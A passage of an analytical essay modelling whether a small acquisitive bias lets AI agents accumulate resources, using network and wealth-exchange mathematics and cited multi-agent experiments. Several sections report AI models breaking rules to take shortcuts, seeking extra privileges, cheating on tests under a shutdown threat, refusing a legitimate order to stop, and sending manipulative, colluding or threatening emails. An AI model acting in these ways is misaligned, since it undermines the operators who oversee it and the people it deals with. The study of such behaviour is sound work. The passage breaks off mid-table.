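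Economists separately study whether markets drive out investors who make worse decisions, a process they call market selection. This work gives a precise reason to expect small differences to multiply. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* by Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), agents repeatedly divide their wealth among assets, each of which pays out in only one possible state of the world. When a state occurs, each agent's wealth is multiplied by the fraction it had put in that state's asset, divided by the asset's price. All agents pay the same price, so the price cancels when one agent's wealth is divided by another's, just as the odds cancelled in the betting pool described earlier.

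Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One agent knows this and always puts 60% of its wealth on heads and 40% on tails, while another splits its wealth evenly between the two. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. The logarithm of this ratio rises on average by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02 per toss. If the first agent started with 1% of their combined wealth, it would typically have half after about 230 tosses.

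Putting too much on the likelier outcome can be worse than ignoring the odds. An agent that puts 70% on heads falls behind the first agent by about 2.3% per toss, slightly more than one that splits evenly.

Easley and colleagues say that an agent survives if its share of wealth stays above some fixed level, and vanishes if its share tends to zero. An agent survives only if the logarithm of its wealth never falls more than a limited amount behind that of any competitor. If one agent has a constant edge, however small, this gap grows without limit and the other agents eventually vanish. In their model, the size of the economy doesn't affect wealth ratios, as long as that size stays within fixed limits.

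*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that accurate beliefs and patience determine which agents survive in economies where they can trade every risk. Patience resembles a bias toward keeping wealth. In one version of Easley and colleagues' model, each agent spends a fixed fraction of its wealth per period and invests the rest. If two agents have the same beliefs but one reinvests 99% and the other 98%, the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's rises by about 1% per period and doubles in about 68 periods.

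Selection of this kind may take too long to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calls the process "excessively slow" when investors differ only in their beliefs. It also finds that slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market. Blume and Easley add that their conclusions may fail in incomplete markets, where agents cannot trade every risk. AI agents competing for computing time or access rights would probably face incomplete markets, since few such resources have a full set of markets.

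Growth also affects whether accepting more risk helps an agent survive. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) finds that only one agent survives in the long run in a growing economy, and that it is the least risk-averse one if the agents are otherwise alike. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and patience but risk-aversion coefficients of 1 and 1.05, where a lower coefficient means accepting more risk. Muraviev's formula for their best spending plans implies that, as the economy grows, the bolder agent's spending grows in proportion to the more cautious agent's spending raised to the power 1.05.

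This is the same law that a biased group with a 5% edge follows in a closed set of agents with no losses. It requires the same enormous growth, and if total spending stays constant, neither agent's share changes. Limited resources therefore affect the two traits in opposite ways. A tendency to take more produces a much larger gain for a given amount of growth when resources change hands, whereas a taste for risk brings no lasting gain unless the total grows.

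### Agents competing for limited capacity

Some resources have a capacity that agents can overload. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, March 2026) reports on seven small language models that shared such a resource for 500 rounds at a time. In each round, between one and six agents could use it without overloading it. Each model forecast the next round's demand from recent rounds. A program then decided at random whether the agent would try for access, with a probability that depended on the forecast and the agent's disposition. "Followers" tended to try when the forecast left room, and "anti-followers" tended to do the opposite.

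The more sophisticated groups, which mixed different models and let agents adapt to their results, caused more overloads than simple random agents when capacity was below about half the number of agents. When capacity was more plentiful, the same groups caused almost none.

Johnson also found that some individuals did very well while the group failed. When the resource had room for only one agent and agents could form groups, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet followers won 84.2% of their rounds. An agent won a round either by using the resource without an overload or by holding back during one. Successful use was possible in at most 8.5% of rounds, so about nine tenths or more of the followers' wins must have come from holding back rather than from grabbing the scarce resource.

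Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with groups of three or four larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sorted 154 agents into groups by behaviour. The most frequent requesters asked for the resource in 85% of rounds but got it in only about 11%. Moderate requesters asked in 59% of rounds and got it in about 38%. Those who rarely asked got it in about 2%. (The success figures come from subtracting the rounds in which an agent's request met an overload from all the rounds in which it made a request.)

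Agents with a moderate appetite did best on these numbers, but Mori and Johnson sorted the agents partly by success per request, so some difference in success between the groups was guaranteed. The agents also came from different runs with different capacities, so the moderate ones may have done better because they faced less competition.

The agents' instructions strongly affected how often they overloaded the resource. With three agents and room for one, groups told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and groups told to be cautious did so in 25%. If each agent had made a request at random one third of the time, they would have overloaded it in 26% of rounds.

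Neither study can show whether a 5% edge compounds, because nothing carried over from one round to the next. An agent that got the resource in round 10 had no better chance of getting it in round 11. An overload also wasted the resource, so a greedy request did not transfer anything to the agent that made it. In the growth equation, each extra request lowers g for everyone, including the agent that makes it.

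### Which real resources fit which case?

The table gives the closest match for some resources that AI agents might hold. The matches are judgements, because nobody seems to have measured g and c for agents outside simulations.

| Resource | What usually happens to it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Followers, citations and stored data | Holders rarely lose them | Growth without losses |
| Customers in a mature market | They switch between suppliers | Fixed total with turnover |
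| Processor time on a shared cluster | The operator reallocates it, often within hours | Turnover, if past use affects the next allocation |
| Money in a trading account | It grows, but the agent also has losses and the owner makes withdrawals | Gains and losses together |
| Bandwidth and charging slots | Unused capacity lapses | Competition for capacity, with nothing to accumulate |
| Access rights | Operators grant them more readily than they revoke them | Growth without losses, until no further rights remain |

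Money can fit more than one row. In a betting pool, one agent's gain is another's loss, whereas a whole economy can grow while its money changes hands. In *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, Greenberg and Gao (2023) divide most models of wealth into two similar classes. In one, agents exchange a fixed total in pairs. In the other, each agent's wealth also varies on its own, so the total can change. Money can also barely move, as in the simulated Nepalese town, where agents kept almost their entire windfall.

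Whether market share behaves like a fixed resource depends on whether existing customers can switch suppliers, which is easy to miss because shares always add up to 100%. If customers never leave their first supplier, shares change only as new customers arrive, and the growth-only calculation applies. The market would then have to grow by an impossible amount for a biased agent with a 1% share to reach half, even with a 5% edge. If existing customers choose again every month, and are more likely to pick suppliers that already have many customers, the same agent could reach half in about eight years.

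Computing power raises the opposite problem, because the world's supply of it keeps growing but frequent reallocation can make that growth almost irrelevant. Suppose a cluster doubles in size each year and its operator reallocates all of its processors every hour. It goes through about 8,760 turnovers while it doubles once, so as long as each allocation depends on the last, the outcome would be almost the same as for a cluster of constant size.

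## Is the bias a fixed trait or does it change with circumstances?

Both the underlying AI model and its circumstances affect how acquisitively an agent behaves, and they matter about equally in the most controlled experiment so far. The network model leaves out circumstances, because each node draws its fitness once and keeps it. If an agent's advantage changes over time instead, how much it accumulates depends mainly on the advantage's long-run average. Swings that average to zero add little, even if each is as large as a steady advantage that would eventually win almost everything.

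### When do agents take shortcuts?

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each of their seven workplace tasks in eight versions, which differed in the rules, the stakes and the routes open to the agent. Ten models tried every version three times, which gives 210 runs per version. (Some counts in the table come from the published differences and the overall total.)

| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
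|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: the rules forbid the shortcut | 4 | 1.9% |
| Someone is monitoring the agent | 6 | 2.9% |
| The rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 | 1.4% |
| The rules allow the shortcut | 17 | 8.1% |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 | 0.5% |
| The official route is blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

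Blocking the official route raised the rate at which agents took shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, while telling them that success was critical made no difference. Agents mostly took shortcuts because they were stuck. In 74 of the 83 clearest cases, the agent had tried the official route first.

The "does not help" row contains only one case, which is evidence against a fixed desire for resources. An agent that liked having more could have taken the shortcut there without breaking any rule. But this evidence is limited because some of the shortcuts involve no resources. The blocked version is also an imperfect measure of acquisitive bias. An agent that moves another team's credits because nothing else will finish the job breaks the rules but arguably takes no more than the task needs.

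Differences between models were about as large as the effect of the blocked route. The two Gemini models took shortcuts in 17% of their runs and the other eight models in 2.2%, about an eightfold difference, compared with about ninefold for the blocked route. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any version.

However, even the Gemini models' high rate was easy to change. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, they took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to four of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem. A node's fitness in the network model does not change with circumstances in this way.

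### Do the same models stand out elsewhere?

In *SysAdmin*, power-seeking rates ranged from 0% of tasks for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, after correction for the automated judge's errors. The other five models were between 0.3% and 1.5%. A Gemini model had the highest rate in both benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of only 0.8%, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its rate.

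Some of these differences may have little to do with acquisitiveness. Gemini 2.5 Pro often began later tasks from a queue it could see, guessing what they involved, and the researchers attribute some of its flagged behaviour to this kind of confusion. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, which may have left it fewer chances to overreach. The cause of a difference does not matter for fitness as long as the difference persists, but a habit that depends on a visible queue might disappear in a job without one.

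The ranking also depends on which behaviour is counted. GPT-5-mini scored highest for acquiring resources, at 3.7% of tasks before correction, while no other model exceeded 0.8%. But the judge's overall verdict was that GPT-5-mini sought power in only 0.8% of its tasks.

Circumstances had similar effects to those in the workplace tasks. Threatening to terminate the agent if it passed too few tests did not consistently increase power-seeking. The judge flagged power-seeking in 14 of 700 tasks without the threat and 7 of 700 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Difficulty seemed to matter more. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer. But longer tasks also offer more opportunities to seek power, and the rate per turn only roughly doubled.

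The largest effect came from prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 runs with that instruction. An operator can therefore create a strong bias deliberately, whatever the model does by default.

### Scarcity and the size of the stakes

An agent's own condition may also affect the bias. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They found false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats in 12.6% of the emails. This measures misconduct rather than acquisition, though much of the misconduct could help an agent gain money or stock.

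Low inventory multiplied the odds of a misaligned email by 1.58, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. This result is weaker than it looks, because two other AI judges gave ratios of 1.36 and 1.31, neither clearly different from no effect. Counting only emails that all three judges flagged gives a ratio of 1.10. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

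Differences between the 13 models were much bigger, with rates from 3.5% to 38.1%, an odds ratio of about 17. This range probably exaggerates the true spread, since some models sent few emails (one sent only 21). Rates varied far more between models from the same developer than between developers' averages.

But individual agents also changed over time. The odds of misconduct fell by about a tenth every 30 days, or roughly three quarters over the year. This decline appeared within individual agents' records, so it did not happen only because the worst-behaved businesses went bankrupt.

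Even a change in the units of a game's penalties can alter a model's behaviour. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. They multiplied all the penalties by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player that only tried to minimise its penalties should have behaved the same way at every scale.

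| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five at one scale and the most cooperative at another. The effect of instructions also varied with scale. Telling Claude and Gemini to be selfish made them cooperate less at most scales, but more at the two smallest.

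Defecting in a game about prison sentences is only a rough stand-in for taking extra resources, but the result suggests that a bias measured at one scale may not hold at another. If an agent's budget grows from cents to thousands of dollars, its behaviour could change just because the numbers in its prompt are larger.

### A fixed preference can give a changing edge

An agent's behaviour can vary with circumstances even if its underlying preferences do not. In the energy experiment described earlier, agents preserved a shared reserve when it renewed quickly and ran it down when it renewed slowly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this behaviour with that of self-interested optimisers that give each round a fixed fraction of the previous round's weight.

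With a weight of 95%, the optimisers preserve the reserve in every condition. With a weight of 90%, they preserve it only when renewal can keep up with demand. In the scarcest condition, their reserve is on average 58% below the level at which it renews fastest. For the three models, this shortfall was between 39% and 58%. In the milder scarcity condition, the optimisers' shortfall is 36%, and the models' was between 13% and 36%.

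A constant degree of impatience could thus explain why the same agents seem restrained in one setting and greedy in another. But the network model requires a constant advantage, which constant preferences do not guarantee.

### Which changes affect who gets ahead?

Only the ratio between agents' fitnesses matters, so a circumstance that makes every agent take 5% more gives none of them an advantage. Circumstances affect the competition only if agents face different ones or react differently to the same one.

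There is good evidence that models react differently to the same circumstances. In the payoff experiment, differences in how models responded to the stakes accounted for three times as much variation as the response they shared. In *SysAdmin*, the termination threat led GPT-5.2 to cheat more on tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier tasks to keep its pass rate high enough. Grok 4 more often refused a legitimate order to stop work.

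An agent's edge over a rival can therefore change whenever their shared circumstances change, even if neither agent is retrained or given new instructions.

### Adding up a changing edge

As before, each turnover multiplies the biased group's odds by 1 plus its edge. If the edge changes, the logarithms add up:

ln(final odds) − ln(starting odds) = ln(1 + s_1) + ln(1 + s_2) + … + ln(1 + s_n)

where s_1 is the edge in the first turnover, s_2 the edge in the second, and so on. A steady 5% edge adds about 4.9 over 100 turnovers, which takes a group from 1% of all resources to 57%.

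Now suppose that the edge averages zero but swings up and down with a standard deviation of 5%, independently each time. The swings mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of turnovers. After 100 turnovers they typically move the log-odds by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. A group that starts with 1% would usually end up with between 0.5% and 1.5%. (This assumes that the whole group swings together, as copies of one model might. If its members swing independently, the group's total moves even less.)

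Swings also slightly lower the typical growth rate, because gains and losses compound, as in the yard-sale model. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022) use the standard formula for this effect in *Statistical Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Stochastic Models of Growth*: fluctuations with standard deviation σ lower the typical growth rate by σ²/2. For 5% swings, the reduction adds up to about 0.12 over 100 turnovers.

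Most agents would probably have a small lasting edge as well as swings. Kemp and Bettencourt show how the two compare. If agents start with equal resources, the variance of the logarithm of their holdings after time t is

σ²t + σ_G²t²

where σ is the size of the random fluctuations and σ_G is the spread of lasting growth rates between agents. The second term starts out smaller but eventually dominates. With the values in one of their simulations, 15% for σ and 2.5% for σ_G, it takes over after 36 years.

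By the same reasoning, a steady 1% edge outweighs independent 5% swings after about 25 turnovers, and a steady 0.1% edge does after about 2,500. A small fixed trait can therefore matter in the long run even if circumstances explain most of what an agent does on any given day.

The log-odds also tend to change more when each swing lasts longer. If the edge is redrawn only every 20 turnovers, 100 turnovers contain five independent swings, and the typical change rises from 0.5 to about 2.2. An agent that spends months in one setting could therefore build up a large lead from a bias that appears only in that setting.

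Rare circumstances can also contribute a large part of the bias's total effect. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts at the rates in the first table, each shortcut brings it 20% more than it needs, and its rivals never take extra. Its edge (the shortcut rate times the extra amount) is then about 0.4% in ordinary conditions and 3.5% when the official route is blocked. If the route is blocked in ten turnovers out of 100, those ten add about 0.34 to the log-odds, as much as the other 90 combined. A test under ordinary conditions alone would miss about half of the effect.

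### Networks in which fitness changes

In *Dynamical Fitness Models*, Cipriani and Fontanari (2019) build a network model in which each node's fitness changes over time. The fitness is a sum of random increments, and the outcome depends on which increments the sum includes.

- If only the most recent few count, fitness is constantly refreshed. A node's average chance of gaining a link then depends on how many links it has, much as in the older model without fitness. Cipriani and Fontanari prove that condensation cannot occur in this case.
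- If only the first few count, fitness changes for a while and then stays fixed. The network then behaves like the Bianconi-Barabási model.
- If every increment counts, fitness keeps growing. The percentage differences between old nodes shrink as their increments average out, so fitness again has little influence on which of them gains a link. Simulations suggest that condensation may still occur if fitness grows in step with the network.

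An agent whose behaviour depends on a new prompt for every job resembles the first case, and an agent that keeps the habits it learned in training resembles the second. But the proofs give the probability of gaining a link only up to a constant factor, so they can't distinguish a 5% advantage from none.

### Type dependence and scale dependence

The agent's edge could change with its own holdings as well as with time or circumstances. Economists distinguish between these cases. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) examines why top incomes in the United States have pulled away so quickly since the 1970s. The standard explanation assumes Gibrat's law, under which the distribution of growth rates is the same at every income level. The paper shows that this explanation predicts a much slower change than the one that occurred.

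They consider two departures from that law. Under type dependence, some people, such as successful entrepreneurs, have higher average growth than others, at least for a while, because of who they are or what they do. Under scale dependence, growth depends on how much someone already has.

Type dependence can make inequality rise quickly, and scale dependence can make it rise immediately. For instance, if a change in the economy raises every income to the power 1.1, someone who earned 10 times the lowest income now earns 12.6 times the lowest income, and someone who earned 100 times the lowest now earns 158 times the lowest.

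Attachment fitness is a form of type dependence, since a node with a fitness of 1.05 has the same 5% advantage at any size. If an agent's advantage changes with its holdings, the advantage is scale dependent, and a single number cannot describe the agent's fitness.

### An edge that fades

An acquisitive agent may become less acquisitive once it has plenty, or its operator may watch large accounts more closely. The commerce study's inventory result weakly supports this, since agents with little stock seemed to behave worse.

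Suppose a group's edge is 5% when it holds almost nothing and falls linearly as its odds (its share divided by everyone else's) rise, reaching zero when it has 10% of all resources. If the group starts with 1%, it reaches about 5% after 46 turnovers. The bias multiplies its holdings at first, but the group cannot take over because its share never passes 10%.

If the edge declines more slowly, halving each time the group's odds double, each turnover adds the same fixed amount to those odds. A multiplicative bias that weakens with size in this way can therefore look exactly like an additive one. A group that starts at 1% with a 5% edge reaches just under 6% after 100 turnovers, compared with 57% if the edge had stayed at 5%.

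Retraining can make an edge fade with time. If repeated updates halve a 5% edge every 20 turnovers, the edge adds up to only about 1.4 over all future turnovers, enough to raise a group's share of resources from 1% to about 4%. But removing the bias does not reverse the group's earlier gains. If an update removed the edge after 50 turnovers at full strength, a group that started with 1% would still have about 10% of all resources.

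### An edge that grows

Size could also strengthen the bias, for example by letting an agent take things that smaller agents cannot. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested how language models behave when one agent has more power than the rest. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left in it doubled each round, up to the original $120. When all four had equal power, they took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8.9% of decisions. Some dominant agents did so in 100% of decisions.

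The table gives the average fraction of the remaining pool that the dominant agent took per round, after the other three had taken theirs.

| Model | Dominant agent may take up to $30 | Dominant agent may take everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% |
| o3 | 18% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 96% |

The fraction taken depended on both the model and how much it was allowed to take. GPT-4o took the smallest fraction with or without the $30 limit, and GPT-4o-mini took the largest. Removing the limit more than doubled o4-mini's take but hardly changed GPT-5's. The limit itself accounts for part of the difference between the columns.

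How much the agents took also depended on timing. In the runs where the pool lasted to the end, GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large amount in the last, when there were no later rounds to save the pool for. If the test had stopped halfway, they would have appeared restrained.

Borah assigned power by role, so these experiments don't show that an agent becomes greedier as it accumulates resources. The agents were also supposed to earn as much as they could over the game, so taking more was partly their task. But if power from holdings has the same effect as power from a role, an agent's advantage would increase as its holdings grew.

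An edge that grows with an agent's share of resources does little for an agent that starts small. If a group's edge is 5% times its share of all resources, going from 1% to half takes about 2,050 turnovers, compared with 94 for a constant 5% edge. With the share-based edge, a group that starts with 20% reaches half in about 90. Early luck therefore matters more than it does with a fixed trait. Two identical agents can also diverge, because whichever happens to get ahead gains the larger edge, and it loses that edge if it falls behind again.

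### What keeps a lead within limits?

In Kemp and Bettencourt's model, giving slower-growing agents more initial resources can reduce inequality at first, but lasting differences in growth rates later outweigh this effect.

Regular income that does not depend on returns can have a permanent effect on wealth concentration. Astuti (2022), in *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration*, studies a broad class of models in which an agent's next holdings are its current holdings times a random return, plus income such as wages. When average returns stay the same or rise as wealth increases, concentration stays bounded only if this income keeps pace with average wealth.

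For example, an operator might give every agent 100 hours of processor time per month. If the agents' average holdings double each year while the allowance stays the same, the allowance soon becomes negligible and concentration keeps increasing. Doubling the allowance each year as well could limit concentration. The result does not apply to agents whose returns fall as they grow, so if the bias weakens with size, concentration might stay limited even without a rising allowance.

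## What changes when many agents are copies of one model?

When many agents are copies of one model, a shared acquisitive bias can raise the total that the copies hold, but it does not affect how they divide that total among themselves. In the network model, each node has its own independently drawn fitness, whereas 1,000 copies of one AI model running under the same system prompt all share a single draw.

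### A shared fitness cancels out

Suppose every agent in a market is a copy with a fitness of 1 + s. The chance that agent i gains the next unit is then

(1 + s)k_i / Σ_j (1 + s)k_j = k_i / Σ_j k_j

which is the older rule without fitness. In the five-node network, A gets the next link with probability 4/10 whether every node has a fitness of 1 or of 1.05.

An edge therefore depends on who else is in the market. If resources turn over and a biased type holds a share x of them, one turnover raises that share by

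s x(1 − x) / (1 + sx)

With a 5% edge, the type's share grows by about 0.05 of a percentage point per turnover when it holds 1% of everything, 1.2 points when it holds half, 0.4 of a point when it holds 90%, and zero once only copies remain.

Only the effect on shares cancels. If every copy orders 5% more than it needs, suppliers still have to deliver 5% more.

### Which copy ends up with the most?

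If the copies compete with other agents and are the fittest type, Borgs and colleagues' results rule out condensation, because a fixed percentage of newcomers share the highest fitness and the condensation integral is infinite. Together the copies keep a steady share of the links, but each copy's share shrinks as more copies arrive.

Some physicists called condensation the "winner-takes-all" phase, a name that Dereich and colleagues consider "heavily misleading" even for networks where it does occur.

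Luck and age determine the ranking among the copies. If each newcomer brings one link, one of two copies of the same age ends up with more than twice as many links as the other in about two cases out of three. A 5% edge gives a node only 1.4 times as many links as an unbiased node after the network has grown a millionfold. If the network quadruples in size between the arrivals of two copies, the older copy has about twice as many links on average.

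Lodewijks and Ortgiese say that "rich-get-richer" should be read as "old-get-richer" when nodes differ only in their links. So if one copy has fifty times as much as another, we can't tell from that whether their model is acquisitive.

Without newcomers, a single copy can keep a large share, but again by luck. If ten copies start with one unit each and never lose any, their shares settle at random values, and the largest share averages 29% of the copies' total. With 100 copies, the largest share averages about 5%.

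If the total is fixed and units change hands one at a time, it takes about as many turnovers as there are units for one copy to end up with everything the copies hold. With 1,000 units, it would take about 1,000 turnovers on average, whereas a type with a 5% edge needs only about 94 to go from 1% of all resources to half. The type can therefore take over long before any one copy does. (The figures in the last two paragraphs come from standard results on urns and random reallocation, not from studies of AI agents.)

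### Why a shared bias does not average out

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents whose biases are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%. Some agents take too much and others too little, so the group's average bias typically lies within about 0.16% of zero. If the 1,000 agents are copies, they all have the same bias, so the standard deviation of the group's average stays at 5%.

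Most cases probably fall between these two. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that covers them all. If N agents' deviations have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their mean is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term containing N shrinks as the number of agents grows, but ρσ² stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the average bias of the 1,000 agents would still have a standard deviation of about 3.5%, and using a million agents would barely reduce it.

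Ross and colleagues tested seven different models on 64 trading scenarios. They removed each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Averaging the models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. More capable models were more strongly correlated, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Using several models instead of one may therefore cancel less of the error than hoped.

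Copies of one model make even more similar errors than different models do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small language models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for agents running the same model and 0.40 for agents running different ones. Ten agents running the same model provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and going from 5 to 40 agents hardly changed that number.

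Part of the similarity comes from training on people's preferences between answers, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model family. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. But these figures are all for trades or factual errors, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly acquisitive choices correlate across copies.

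There is also a complication if the biases last. Independent biases cancel at first, but the most acquisitive agents then grow fastest and come to make up most of the group. Suppose half of a small group has an edge of 5% over outsiders and the other half has a disadvantage of 5%. After 100 turnovers, the group's odds against outsiders have risen about 66-fold, even though its average edge was zero at the start. (This holds only while the group remains a small part of the market.)

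If a group of copies is equally likely to have either bias, its odds would either grow about 131-fold or shrink to 1/169 of their original value. The average outcome is about the same as for agents that aren't copies, but the whole result for a company that deploys copies depends on which bias they share.

### When does the type's total matter?

If attachment is exactly proportional, the biased type's expected total grows at the same rate however its copies divide it. Each copy draws units in proportion to (1 + s)k_i, and these weights add up to (1 + s)B, where B is the type's total. One agent with 1,000 units therefore has the same expected growth as 1,000 copies with one unit each.

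The same goes for the chance of taking over a large fixed pool. Twenty copies with one unit each and a 5% edge together have a 62% chance of eventually taking everything, the same as one agent with 20 units and the same edge. Each copy's chance of ending up with everything is about 3%.

Pooling makes a difference if gains are not proportional to holdings. With the exponent of 1.25 measured for citations, 100 equal copies that merged their holdings would attract new units 3.2 times as strongly as they did separately. With an exponent of 0.8, the merged copies would attract new units only 0.4 times as strongly.

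What a type's total holdings mean depends on who can use them. If one company runs 1,000 copies and their earnings go into one account, the type's total is the company's holdings. Counting each copy's share separately would make the company look smaller than it is.

If the copies serve separate owners, nobody can spend their combined holdings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for employees of its San Francisco office, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. When both sides use copies of one model, an extra $5 for the seller's agent is $5 less for the buyer's, so the copies gain nothing as a group.

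Competition between copies can even turn the bias into a loss. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) considers agents that bid for tasks, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If a task is worth $10 to every copy, they all bid $10, and the winner makes no profit.

If one copy overbids by 5%, it wins every auction but still pays only $10, the second-highest bid. The task is worth $10, so the bias costs the copy's owner nothing. If every copy overbids by 5%, the winner pays $10.50 for the same task, and its owner loses 50 cents.

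Copies with separate owners do not always compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), rival firms used identical pricing agents. With three firms, the agents repeatedly undercut one another and split the profit unevenly, at 42%, 34% and 23%. With four firms, all the agents charged the highest permitted price from period 74 on and split the profit equally.

Customers of the four firms were in effect dealing with a single seller, so the type's total would be the better measure of its market power. But these were single runs, so they don't show that adding a fourth firm caused the change.

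Copies might also favour one another even if they had different owners. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asks models whether they regard a deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences as themselves, and whether they would accept it as a substitute. An agent that regarded other copies as itself might treat their holdings as its own, whoever legally owned them.

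### Two types in a collaboration network

A good reputation can belong to a type of agent, so a newly deployed copy benefits from it immediately. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's July 2026 collaboration networks work this way, although they involve communication rather than resources.

Each network began with two unconnected agents of each type. At each step there was a 25% chance that a new agent contacted existing ones, a 25% chance that existing agents contacted a new one, and a 50% chance that existing agents contacted each other. A newcomer was equally likely to be of either type. The agent making contact wrote a paragraph arguing for collaboration, and the recipient decided how many tokens, rounds of exchange and how much reasoning effort to grant. (Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe a testbed of 100 agents, but 100 steps at these settings would produce only about 54.)

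The protocol itself made prominent types more visible but chose at random among the agents of each type. An agent's own record therefore brought it no extra contacts, and an early lead could compound for a type but not for a single copy.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that each type's share of communication settles at a stable equilibrium if exactly one such equilibrium exists. They give a condition that guarantees this, but it seems too strict to hold at their default settings. Their simulations give better support. In two pairs of models, each run 50 times, the predicted shares differed from the simulated ones by 10% to 11% on average.

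Neither type takes over, because half of all newcomers belong to each type regardless of history. If recipients gave 5% more weight to messages from one type, its share of outgoing communication would settle at about 51.6%. (This figure comes from solving the protocol's rules and is not in the paper.) The original network model gives a similar result, with a biased half receiving 52.4% of incoming links.

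Larger models generally became more influential than smaller ones from the same family, where influence is the communication a type of agent sends divided by what it receives. But the system prompt could matter more than the model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, agents told to explain became more influential than those told to verify, and proponents in a debate became more influential than opponents. Both results held even when the explainers and proponents used a weaker Gemini model than the verifiers and opponents, which stayed on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

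Copies of one model can thus have different fitnesses if their prompts differ, which is why a type has to include the system prompt. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from message quality. Recipients saw the sender's role and model name and were told to favour the agent they judged more reliable, so they may have relied on those labels.

### When newcomers follow the majority

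In the collaboration networks, chance alone decided each newcomer's type. Developers who deploy a new agent may instead look at which models others use. The fitter type's share tends to one if each newcomer copies a single randomly chosen neighbour, but the less fit type can win if newcomers follow the majority of several neighbours.

Jordan analyses an example where each newcomer links to three existing nodes. The newcomer joins the type that most of them belong to, except that it still joins the fitter type 10% of the time when only one of the three belongs to that type. Although this exception gives the fitter type a second advantage, Jordan proves that the less fit type has a positive probability of dominating as long as the fitter type's fitness advantage is below about 54%.

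When newcomers follow the majority, an early lead reinforces itself. If newcomers simply joined the majority, a type that attracted 60% of links would get about 65% of newcomers. A 5% fitness edge has a smaller effect: a type with 60% of link-ends would get only about 61% of new links. Solving Jordan's equation for a 5% edge shows that the less fit type tends to take over once it has about 66% of all link-ends, which it can reach by luck while the network is small.

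Jordan ran 10,000 simulations, each with 100,000 nodes, for a range of edges:

| Edge of the fitter type | Runs in which the other type appeared to be taking over |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0% |

When the fitter type had a 5% edge, the less fit type still won about a quarter of the time. What the first few developers happen to choose could therefore decide whether a slightly acquisitive model beats a more restrained one. The less fit type's chances probably also depend on the starting network, so the percentages might not carry over to other cases.

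### How alike are copies?

So far we have treated each type as having one fixed fitness, but whether copies agree or diverge can depend on very small differences in their prompts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked each copy in a group of four to decide, without communicating with the others, whether to take part in an activity. The aim was for a third of the group to take part. Each prompt could also include an identifier, a long string of digits and letters irrelevant to the task.

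When each copy had its own random identifier, the copies of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose almost independently. When all four had the same identifier, they usually made the same choice:

| What the four copies received | Model | Groups in which all four agreed | Expected from independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
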